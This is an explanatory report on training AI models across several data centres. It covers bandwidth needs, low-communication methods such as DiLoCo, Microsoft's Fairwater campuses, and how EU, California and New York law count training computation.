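Most arguments for using several sites concern electricity. Requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and they could more easily find new customers for several smaller loads. The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and to link distant sites when they have no better option, probably for runs above 10 gigawatts.

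The calculation leaves out hardware failures, which matter a good deal with 3.7 million GPUs. If each GPU failed once a year, one would fail every 8.5 seconds, or about once every two steps. This would be a problem on one campus too, so it is not an argument against using 23 campuses, but it gives developers another reason to look for training methods that do not stop the whole run for every fault.

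### Exchanging results less often

Sites connected by a slow link can also use it less often. If the link had a tenth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, an exchange every ten steps would bring the overhead back to about 4 percent. The sites' copies of the model would then differ between exchanges, which might affect the quality of the finished model.

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The sites then average how far their weights have moved since the last exchange. If two sites start with a weight of 2 and reach 2.8 and 2.6, the average movement is 0.7. Plain averaging would set both copies to 2.7. DiLoCo instead treats the average movement as a gradient and applies an update with momentum,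 which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites by making fewer exchanges, though each exchange still contains one number for every weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors could let sites train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which at 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

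The loss grows with the number of separate copies of the model. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. As a crude extrapolation, assuming each further eightfold increase has the same effect, two campuses with one copy each would need about 14 percent more computation to train an equally good model, and 23 would need about 80 percent more. If these figures are roughly right, a company able to build fast links would do better to pay for them and split every batch between its campuses.

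Later versions have made the comparison closer. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which avoids bursts of traffic and lets the sites keep computing during the exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) also removed the need for every site to take part in each exchange. In the experiments, groups of chips called learners send one of 24 fragments at every step, so each fragment is sent once every 24 steps. A central program combines the updates that arrive in time, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A failed learner drops out and rejoins later without stopping the others.

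They compared training with eight learners to standard data-parallel training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. At the largest size, the new method averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks and the standard method 67.8 percent. On image benchmarks, the standard method scored 0.8 to 2.1 points higher at all three sizes. In a longer run with a 5-billion-weight model and a trillion tokens, the image scores were practically equal and the new method's text score was 0.3 points lower. These results suggest a much smaller loss than the factor of 1.5, at least for eight learners that exchange something at every step.

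The longer run also used the most computation of any in these comparisons, about 3 × 10²² FLOP at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about 1/3,000 of Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier models. Douillard and colleagues argue that the method compares better with standard training as the scale grows. Their longer runs give some support for this, but don't establish that the trend would hold up to 3,000 times as much computation.

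In a simulation of eight data centres training a model of 5 billion weights, with one second of computing per step, standard training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second when the sites also compressed each number in the update from 16 bits to 4. In a separate test, compressing to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

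Google also tried the method over real distances. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had not reserved the bandwidth it would have for a large conventional run. The result is better evidence that the new method works on modest links than that conventional training fails over long distances.

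Results from other 2026 work are more mixed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets sites agree only approximately on their weights, so that more of the exchange can happen in the background. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, training progress was similar to DiLoCo's, and the method made much better use of the chips. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo run across three different supercomputers. Communication overhead was only 6 percent with an exchange every 1,000 steps, but the resulting model was clearly worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. The paper concludes that training across facilities is for now of "operational rather than competitive" value. This test of a small model on one set of sites is limited evidence of what Google could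 achieve, but it shows that the quality loss can be substantial.

The largest models trained at several distant sites come from start-ups that train over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) recommends calling this decentralised training when the computers belong to a community of contributors, and distributed training when one organisation coordinates its own distant sites. The two approaches share some techniques but have budgets of different sizes. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights, and its contributors' computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Kryś and colleagues found that models of this kind do worse than others of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a smaller model trained with a similar amount of computation, so the distance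 between sites may explain only part of the gap.

In December 2025, the start-up Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Douillard and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on the result. The model has a thousandth as many weights as the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, and the network used to train it had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

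### Generating rollouts far from the trainer

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because sites that only generate rollouts (the model's attempts at a task) need no gradients. A central trainer sends these sites the current weights, and they return rollouts for the next update without having to exchange anything with one another.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token. A gradient for a model of 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, as much as 1.6 million such attempts. The weights the trainer sends out are as large as a gradient, and a 10-gigabit link would deliver them in about 51 seconds. Sites don't have to stop and wait for them in asynchronous reinforcement learning, because each site keeps generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new weights arrive.

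Generating the attempts also takes up much of the chips' time. It requires about half as many operations as calculating gradients, but according to Epoch AI it takes more GPU-hours because memory speed limits it. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest example in Epoch AI's survey of training over the internet. More than 800 separate computers, or nodes, helped train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The trainer discarded groups of attempts that gave no useful signal about which were better, so more were needed. Generation used four times as much computation as training, so about 80 percent of the computation could take place away from the trainer.

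Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the distributed training or a more general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, used asynchronous reinforcement learning on a larger scale but in a centralised setting, so it supports the view that the method scales but doesn't test whether it works across distant sites.

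Rollouts are probably the easiest work for a company with several campuses to move to another site, whether or not that site then counts as part of the training run.

### Large runs that have used more than one data centre

Several well-known models have been trained in more than one data centre, but two data centres can be neighbouring buildings. Fibre between neighbouring buildings adds a few microseconds of delay, and a company that owns the land between them can lay as much fibre as it likes. Campuses in the same region are an intermediate case. Patel and colleagues describe three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles from each other, and another about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Fibre adds about 0.4 milliseconds of delay over 50 miles. Patel and colleagues also report that Google has software that can divide synchronous training among the campuses of a region.

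Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across multiple data centres. Its report doesn't give the distances between them, only that the network's delay and bandwidth were good enough. Google used synchronous data-parallel training again for Gemini 2.5. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes several pods of 8,960 chips each, spread over multiple data centres, but also gives no distances. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 2 and 20 pods and 20 to 200 megawatts, most likely about 40 megawatts. It suspects that the pods were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. One large campus can easily supply 40 megawatts, so a lack of power would not have forced Google to use distant sites.

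*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the goodput of the Gemini 2.5 run at 93 percent, meaning that it made useful training progress at 93 percent of the rate of an uninterrupted run. Hardware problems interrupted the training several times an hour. A similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which was trained at a smaller scale, was 97 percent. Larger runs have more failures wherever the chips are, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of distance.

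Even less is public about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Kryś and colleagues list it and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained at multiple sites, but note that the distances between the sites are unknown. The sites used for any of these runs could have been a few miles apart or in different states.

The clearest test of synchronous training over a long distance comes from Nvidia, which has added multi-site training to its NeMo software and argues that larger models need more computing power than a single facility can supply. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested splitting batches between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, with a model of 340 billion weights. The fibre delay at that distance is about 5 milliseconds each way. At 16 bits per weight, an update is about 5.4 terabits, roughly 1/200 the size of the update in the 10-gigawatt design. A link of 28 terabits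 per second could carry it in the same 190 milliseconds, and existing undersea cables have several times that capacity. The test is good evidence that 1,000 kilometres is not too far for synchronous training, but it does not show whether anyone can build and run links of several petabits per second over that distance.

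## What Microsoft's Fairwater network is and what has been trained on it

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for the standard design of its data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. The fibre link between the two covers about 1,130 kilometres, slightly more than the distance in Nvidia's test. In September 2025, Guthrie wrote in Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* that several identical sites were under construction elsewhere in the United States. Outsiders know the size of the first two campuses fairly well, but know much less about what has been trained across both.

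### How big the two campuses are

Microsoft's announcements mention "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs but not an exact count or the power capacity of either campus. The most detailed figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Each row gives the total for the campus at that date. The power figures cover only the computing hardware. One H100 equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an older Nvidia GPU.

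| Campus and buildings | In operation | Power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlanta, 1–2 | October 2025 | 321 | 388,000 | 12.2 |
| Atlanta, 1–4 | June 2026 | 636 | 769,000 | 24.1 |
| Wisconsin, 1 | April 2026 | 369 | 446,000 | 14.0 |
| Wisconsin, 1–2 | February 2027 (projected) | 737 | 889,000 | 27.9 |
| Wisconsin, 1–11 | May 2028 (projected) | 2,263 | 4,528,000 | 85.7 |

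The two campuses now have about 1,005 megawatts between them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Atlanta's 636 megawatts could easily be 450 or 890.

*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) gives a chip count for the Atlanta campus. Epoch AI estimates the campus's speed at 1.52 × 10²¹ operations a second. Dividing that by 304,279 gives almost exactly 5 × 10¹⁵, the rated speed of one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, so the count probably derives from Epoch AI's estimate and doesn't confirm it independently. Dividing the Wisconsin building's estimated speed by the same GPU rating gives about 176,000 GPUs, for a total of about 480,000 across both campuses.

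When Microsoft declared the Wisconsin building fully operational in June 2026, its president, Brad Smith, said the state was now home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer". Epoch AI credits OpenAI's site in Abilene with more than twice as much computing power. Smith's claim could be right if he was comparing single clusters (chips on one tightly connected network) rather than whole sites.

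### What is still planned

Microsoft expects to complete a second facility next to the first in Wisconsin in 2028, but Epoch AI projects that the second building will be running in February 2027. Epoch AI based its date partly on the gap between the start of work on the two buildings and partly on a Microsoft statement from March 2025, so Microsoft's more recent date seems safer.

The village board has approved up to 15 more data centres, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). Epoch AI includes nine buildings beyond the second in its projection for 2028 and assumes that they take two years to build. It also assumes better chips, since the nine buildings would add about twice as much computing power per megawatt as the first two.

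Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast that the Wisconsin site would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, including cooling and other overheads. Adding 20 to 40 percent for overheads to the newer projection gives 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts, so the expected size has changed little, but the date has moved back by about half a year.

Microsoft has announced projects in Narvik, Norway, and Loughton, England, that will use similar clusters, but it has not described them as part of the Fairwater training network. Two more buildings are under construction on the Atlanta campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of the company's 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serve AI chips. If so, the two Fairwater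 campuses make up at least half of Microsoft's AI capacity. According to the report, AI will account for about a third of the planned 38 gigawatts by 2032, or nearly 13 gigawatts.

### The network inside a campus

A GPU at a Fairwater site can exchange data with the other 71 GPUs in its rack at 1.8 terabytes a second. An Ethernet network connects it to GPUs in other racks at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second, one-eighteenth as fast. Microsoft stacks the racks on two floors to keep the cables short.

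OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains how the Ethernet network can reach so many chips. OpenAI developed a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) with Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies, and uses it in the Fairwater supercomputers. Each GPU's 800-gigabit connection splits into eight 100-gigabit connections, each leading to a separate network. A switch that could serve 64 connections at full speed can serve 512 of the slower ones.

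With two layers of such switches, each lower switch can use half its ports for GPUs and half for upper switches. An upper switch can reach 512 lower ones, so

GPUs on one network = 256 per lower switch × 512 lower switches = 131,072

A conventional design would need three or four layers of switches for this many GPUs. Epoch AI's figures imply 176,000 GPUs for the Wisconsin building, which is too many for this arrangement. Microsoft might let more GPUs share the upper connections, or divide the building into more than one cluster.

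MRC also sends the pieces of each transfer along hundreds of paths and stops using any path that loses data. It can route around a fault in microseconds, while a conventional network might take seconds or tens of seconds. OpenAI has seen several connections between switches fail briefly within a minute without any measurable effect on pretraining.

Microsoft's Atlanta campus has no backup generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its GPUs, because Microsoft expects the grid to deliver power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. During a synchronous run across both campuses, an outage in Atlanta would also stop the chips in Wisconsin, unless the developer could continue the run without Atlanta.

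### The AI WAN, and the bandwidth a joint run would need

Microsoft calls the fibre network between its AI campuses the AI WAN, for wide area network. The network also connects older supercomputers. Some of the fibre is new, and some is fibre that Microsoft bought years ago and has repurposed. Microsoft keeps the network separate from ordinary cloud traffic and has made the routes as direct as it can.

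Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design can help estimate the bandwidth the two campuses would need to split every batch of a pretraining run. In that design, an exchange may add at most 5 percent to the time per step. The two campuses together are rated at about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, roughly one-eighth the speed of the design's 23 sites combined. In 100 days at 30 percent of their rated speed, they would complete about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 60 times Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier models.

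Suppose the developer shrinks the model and the training data by the same factor, which is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The model then has about 25 trillion weights and trains on about 700 trillion tokens. If the batch again grows with the square root of the data, it contains about 650 million tokens. This gives

number of steps = 700 trillion tokens ÷ 650 million tokens ≈ 1.08 million

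time per step = 100 days ÷ 1.08 million ≈ 8 seconds

time allowed for an exchange = 5% of 8 seconds = 0.4 seconds

Atlanta would process about 63 percent of each batch and Wisconsin the rest. Each campus would send the other one complete gradient. At 16 bits per weight, that is 400 terabits. The fibre delay takes up only about 6 milliseconds, so

bandwidth needed = 400 terabits ÷ 0.394 seconds ≈ 1,000 terabits per second

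This is 1 petabit per second in each direction. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies could soon reach this capacity between regions. At 200 terabits per second, the capacity of the MAREA cable, each exchange would take 2 seconds, and together the exchanges would make the run 25 percent longer.

The requirement depends heavily on the size of the model. Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of weights, while the largest model whose training Epoch AI knew in detail in 2025 had 2 trillion. The table keeps the step at eight seconds and varies the number of weights. The amount of fibre needed over 700 miles is based on Epoch AI's design, in which a pair of strands carries 51.2 terabits per second each way.

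| Weights (trillions) | Gradient (terabits) | Bandwidth each way (terabits per second) | Fibre pairs | Miles of single strand |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 32 | 81 | 2 | 2,800 |
| 25 | 400 | 1,015 | 20 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4,061 | 80 | 112,000 |

Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the AI WAN. If Microsoft counts each strand separately, as telecoms companies usually do, a link for the 25-trillion-weight model would need less than a quarter of the total, and a link for 100 trillion weights would need nearly all of it. But the network also has to serve other sites across the country. Larger models would need longer steps, compressed gradients or less frequent exchanges.

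The amount of fibre therefore doesn't rule out a large joint pretraining run, but it doesn't show that one is possible today, because capacity also depends on the optical equipment Microsoft has installed. Microsoft's accounts of the AI WAN give its length but not its bandwidth.

Microsoft also says that linked sites will finish jobs in weeks instead of several months. The two current campuses could not speed up work that much. Even if exchanges between them took no time, a run that took both campuses 100 days would take Atlanta alone about 158 days. A gain as large as Microsoft promises would require the other sites it is building, or a comparison with a much smaller site.

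### "One job" and varied workloads

In Microsoft's announcement, Speirs contrasts the "one job" with the millions of separate applications that a traditional data centre runs for many customers. In his post for Microsoft, Guthrie justifies the AI WAN differently, saying that the company can keep more of its GPUs busy by allocating varied workloads dynamically.

Taken literally, Speirs's account means that the two campuses split the batches of one pretraining run. Guthrie's account of allocation fits a different arrangement, in which Wisconsin might pretrain one model while Atlanta generates rollouts for another. But he did not rule out a joint run. He also wrote that large training jobs are outgrowing single facilities, and that the AI WAN extends the networks inside each site. In his September 2025 post, he described distributed training across several regions as a purpose of the network.

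The most natural way to reconcile them is that Microsoft wants a network that can do both. Guthrie's version needs much less bandwidth. Sending 25 trillion weights to a campus that generates rollouts would take 40 seconds at 10 terabits per second, which is a hundredth of the bandwidth that splitting every batch would require. Microsoft could therefore make good use of the AI WAN without ever pretraining a model across it.

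Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes this division of labour in more detail. According to the article, pretraining typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning can move to another and synthetic data generation goes wherever there is spare capacity. This arrangement is technically sensible, but the article is weak evidence that Microsoft uses it, because it does not attribute the arrangement to the company and a closing note discloses that OpenAI's GPT-5 helped to write parts of the text.

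### Has any model trained across both campuses?

Neither Microsoft's announcements nor OpenAI's account of MRC names a model that trained in Wisconsin and Georgia at once. Microsoft lists the network's users as OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and other AI workloads. GeekWire also reported that the system would train and run models for OpenAI and Microsoft. These statements describe who can use the network, and most were made before the Wisconsin building opened.

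OpenAI comes closest to describing an actual run. It says it trains frontier models on supercomputers including Abilene and Fairwater, and that MRC has helped train several of its models. During the training of a recent model for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, OpenAI's engineers restarted four switches without coordinating with the people running the job. OpenAI doesn't name the model or the site. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) also reports in its abstract that MRC has helped train "the latest frontier models" in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters.

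This is good evidence that large training runs use the kind of network Microsoft has inside its Fairwater sites, but poor evidence about the link between those sites, because both accounts concern clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs at one site. Everything OpenAI says is consistent with a model having trained entirely at Abilene.

The dates also leave little time for a joint run before these accounts appeared. Microsoft began bringing equipment online in Wisconsin in April 2026, and OpenAI published its account on 5 May. A 100-day run that started in mid-April would have ended in late July. A joint run may well have taken place since then. Companies often keep such details secret, so the lack of a named model doesn't rule one out.

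When Microsoft announced the link, Russinovich said that developers needed to be able to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because others had not reached Microsoft's scale. His remark supports the view that Microsoft was building for a need it expected, and makes a large joint run before November 2025 unlikely.

### What the $7.3 billion in Wisconsin pays for

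Microsoft has announced investments of $7.3 billion in Wisconsin. Construction Digital's *Microsoft’s AI Megasite* divides this into $3.3 billion for work already under way and a further $4 billion. *Mount Pleasant*, a page of technical notes on the site, assigns the $3.3 billion to the Fairwater facility now running and the $4 billion to the one next door.

The announced investment can't be the full cost of two working facilities, because the racks of GPUs alone would cost more. Epoch AI puts a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs at about $3 million. "Hundreds of thousands" of GPUs means at least 200,000, which would fill about 2,800 racks and cost $8.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the two facilities would hold about 350,000 GPUs, which would bring the cost of the racks to nearly $15 billion.

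The announced $7.3 billion probably includes little or none of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI's total for the first two Wisconsin buildings is $27.9 billion. In the same proportion, that would be $19 billion for hardware and $8.9 billion for the rest, and the announced sum is somewhat less than the $8.9 billion.

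A smaller figure, $4.7 billion, is Microsoft's estimate of what it will have spent locally on construction in Wisconsin between 2024 and 2028. The suppliers Microsoft mentions are contractors, steel fabricators and makers of electrical equipment and machinery.

Microsoft did not disclose the cost of its Atlanta campus, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Epoch AI estimates it at $24.1 billion, but Microsoft may not have paid all of that up front. The data-centre company QTS built the campus and leases it to Microsoft, so Microsoft presumably pays some of the cost of the buildings through rent.

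Epoch AI's estimates for the two campuses as they now stand add up to $38.1 billion. That is a better starting point than the $7.3 billion for working out what a developer would have to buy for a joint run, because the $7.3 billion excludes Atlanta, includes an unfinished Wisconsin facility, and omits most of the training equipment.

### Linked sites at other companies

Google's reports on Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 remain the strongest published evidence of joint training. Epoch AI also states, in a report on the power demands of frontier training, that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Google has shown that the method works for a leading model, but not necessarily over anything like 700 miles, because it hasn't published the distances between its campuses.

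OpenAI, in its account of MRC, doesn't describe any run that joins Abilene and Fairwater.

Amazon's Project Rainier, unlike Fairwater, is on a single site, with seven buildings on more than 1,200 acres in Indiana, although GeekWire calls it a similar approach. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking lists it as Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle and puts it first among operating sites, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, slightly more than both Fairwater campuses combined. Amazon can connect the whole site with cables a few kilometres long, so a developer could run a job of this size there without a network like the AI WAN.

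## When work at several sites counts as one training run

Calculating a gradient clearly helps to produce a model's weights, so it is part of the training run. Generating the model's training text also helps, though less directly, and a developer may do that months earlier in another state. The number of campuses a run has used depends on how much of this indirect work counts as part of the run.

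### Three possible tests

Under a weights test, sites belong to one run if they calculate updates to the same weights, together or in turn. This covers pretraining and the part of reinforcement learning that updates the weights. It leaves out rollouts, synthetic data and experiments, even when training could not continue without them, because none of these changes the weights.

A model test counts every site whose computation contributes to the finished model. It includes the computation used for rollouts and for any training data the developer generates, but excludes evaluations, abandoned runs and experiments whose results never enter the model. The test also needs a rule for how far back to count. If an older model wrote some of the training data, its own training also contributed to the new model in a sense. Without such a rule, the count would include much of the developer's past computation.

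A project test counts all the work that one project's budget pays for, including failed experiments. An accountant could apply it without knowing how training works. It is usually the widest of the three tests, but it can miss work that the model test includes, such as useful data that an earlier project paid for.

The table shows how much the three counts can differ for an imaginary model. Rollouts take four times as much computation as the updates they feed, as they did for INTELLECT-2, and the whole project uses five times the amount counted under the model test, in line with Cotra's ratio. The other amounts are invented. All figures are in 10²⁵ FLOP.

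| Work | Weights test | Model test | Project test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rollouts | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic data | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Experiments, abandoned runs and evaluations | – | – | 42.0 |
| Total | 5.8 | 10.5 | 52.5 |

### Six arrangements of sites

In the next table, one developer controls all the sites. The last column gives the kind of connection that each arrangement needs.

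| Arrangement | Weights test | Model test | Project test | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites synchronise at every step | Both sites | Both sites | Both sites | Fast link |
| Two sites combine their weights once an hour | Both sites | Both sites | Both sites | Modest link |
| One trainer receives rollouts from five other sites | Trainer only | All six sites | All six sites | Modest link |
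| One site makes synthetic data months before another trains on it | Training site only | Both sites | Both, if the same project pays | None |
| One site does the pretraining and another the reinforcement learning | Both sites | Both sites | Both sites | None |
| Two sites joined by fibre run unrelated jobs | Separate runs | Separate runs | Together only if one project pays for both | None, though a link exists |

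Sites that synchronise at every step are easy to count as one run, because their copies of the model never differ. When sites synchronise less often, it is hard to name an interval at which one run becomes two. Sites that combine their weights once an hour have different copies most of the time, so someone could call them two runs. Low-communication methods already let sites train separately for hundreds of steps. Even if two sites trained separately for three months and averaged their weights once at the end, the finished model would depend on the work of both. If the developer instead kept the better copy and deleted the other, the site with the deleted copy would count only under the project test.

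The tests differ most on rollouts. If generating them takes four-fifths of the computation in reinforcement learning, the weights test leaves out five of the six sites and most of the work. Those five sites run recent versions of the model, and their output goes straight into its next updates, so it seems odd to say that they took no part in the run.

Synthetic data is harder to assign because a developer can reuse it for later models. A developer that trains three models on the same generated text could charge the whole cost to each, which counts it three times, or charge a third to each. Dividing the cost requires knowing how many models will use the text, and the developer may not know that when it finishes the first one.

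Pretraining at one site and reinforcement learning at another count as one run under all three tests, because reinforcement learning changes the weights that pretraining produced. Developers often call the two phases separate runs, which makes sense for scheduling, since they can happen at different times on different chips. Under the weights test, any rollouts that the second site generates still don't count.

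Microsoft plans to allocate varied workloads among its campuses, which could often produce the last arrangement in the table. The Wisconsin campus might be used to pretrain one model while the Atlanta campus serves users of another. If Atlanta were instead running experiments for the Wisconsin model, the two sites would count together under the project test, but still not under the other two.

### How existing laws add up computation

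Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so lawmakers have had to choose between similar tests. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define two measures of training computation. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the computation that contributes directly to weight updates, which is close to the weights test. To check whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, they should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which is close to the model test.

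The wider measure includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It must also count the computation used to train any weights that it merges or averages into the model, so combining weights once an hour instead of at every step would not reduce the total.

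Developers do not have to count evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, or research that helps the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score rollouts, and of parent models used in distillation, where one model's outputs teach a smaller one. These exclusions set a necessary limit on what the model test counts. The wording about humans may become harder to apply as AI systems carry out more of the research, since what a system learns from an experiment could go into the next model without any person learning it.

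The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Any later development by or for the same company is part of the same model and adds to its total training computation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

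The EU compute total doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a chip in Georgia counts the same as one in Wisconsin. One permitted way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed achieved and the time in use, then add up the results for different periods. The developer's location doesn't matter either, provided it places the model on the EU market. Running at 30 percent of their rated speed, the chips at the two Fairwater campuses would together pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four hours, so any sizeable run across both would far exceed it.

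The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission issued them on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to 18 July 2026, which is probably an error. The threshold itself may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

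California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and a shorter counting rule. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Rollouts presumably count, because reinforcement learning requires them. The rule does not mention location or synthetic data. It lists what the total must include without excluding anything else, so a developer cannot be sure that synthetic data is exempt.

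Whether the law applies to the imaginary model above depends on how this gap is resolved. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, but synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. California may clear this up, because its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition. It must consider how easily people outside the company could check whether a model qualifies.

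The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counting rule as California's law. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Location matters only for deciding whether the law applies, which it does if a company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York. A company that trained a model in Wisconsin and Georgia and offered it to New Yorkers would have to count the computation at both sites.

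Some earlier definitions also set a minimum training cost. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as smaller models distilled from them. The amended definition drops both the cost threshold and the reference to distillation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used the same two thresholds, with the cost based on average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 doesn't need a second threshold because it counts fine-tuning as part of the original run.

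Federal law could still override the state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that no federal statute had done so, although a bill in Congress would limit what states can require of AI developers.

### Splitting work to stay under a threshold

In banking, structuring means dividing a large cash deposit into smaller ones so that none is big enough for the bank to report. In compute structuring, a developer that wants to avoid oversight divides a training run into smaller jobs and places them with different cloud companies, so that no company sees a job above the threshold. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes this considerably more feasible, because the separate jobs need to exchange little data. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

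Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between two cloud companies. Each handles 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold in California and New York. The developer's duties don't change, because both states' laws count all the computation used for the model, wherever it took place. But splitting the run does make a false report harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues think that cloud companies could detect parallel jobs by monitoring the traffic between them, but that this would be difficult unless the companies shared information.

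In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about tracking split runs overstated. The article cites research finding that only about a dozen companies own data centres able to supply the computation for frontier models, even when it is split across several locations. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large numbers of chips.

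This is persuasive for the largest runs, but less so for runs just above a legal threshold. About 7,700 GPUs of the type at Fairwater, running at 30 percent of their rated speed, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 2 percent of the estimated 480,000 GPUs at the two campuses. Many more companies could rent that number than could build a frontier data centre, so the short list of owners is little help in identifying who might try to hide a run of this size.

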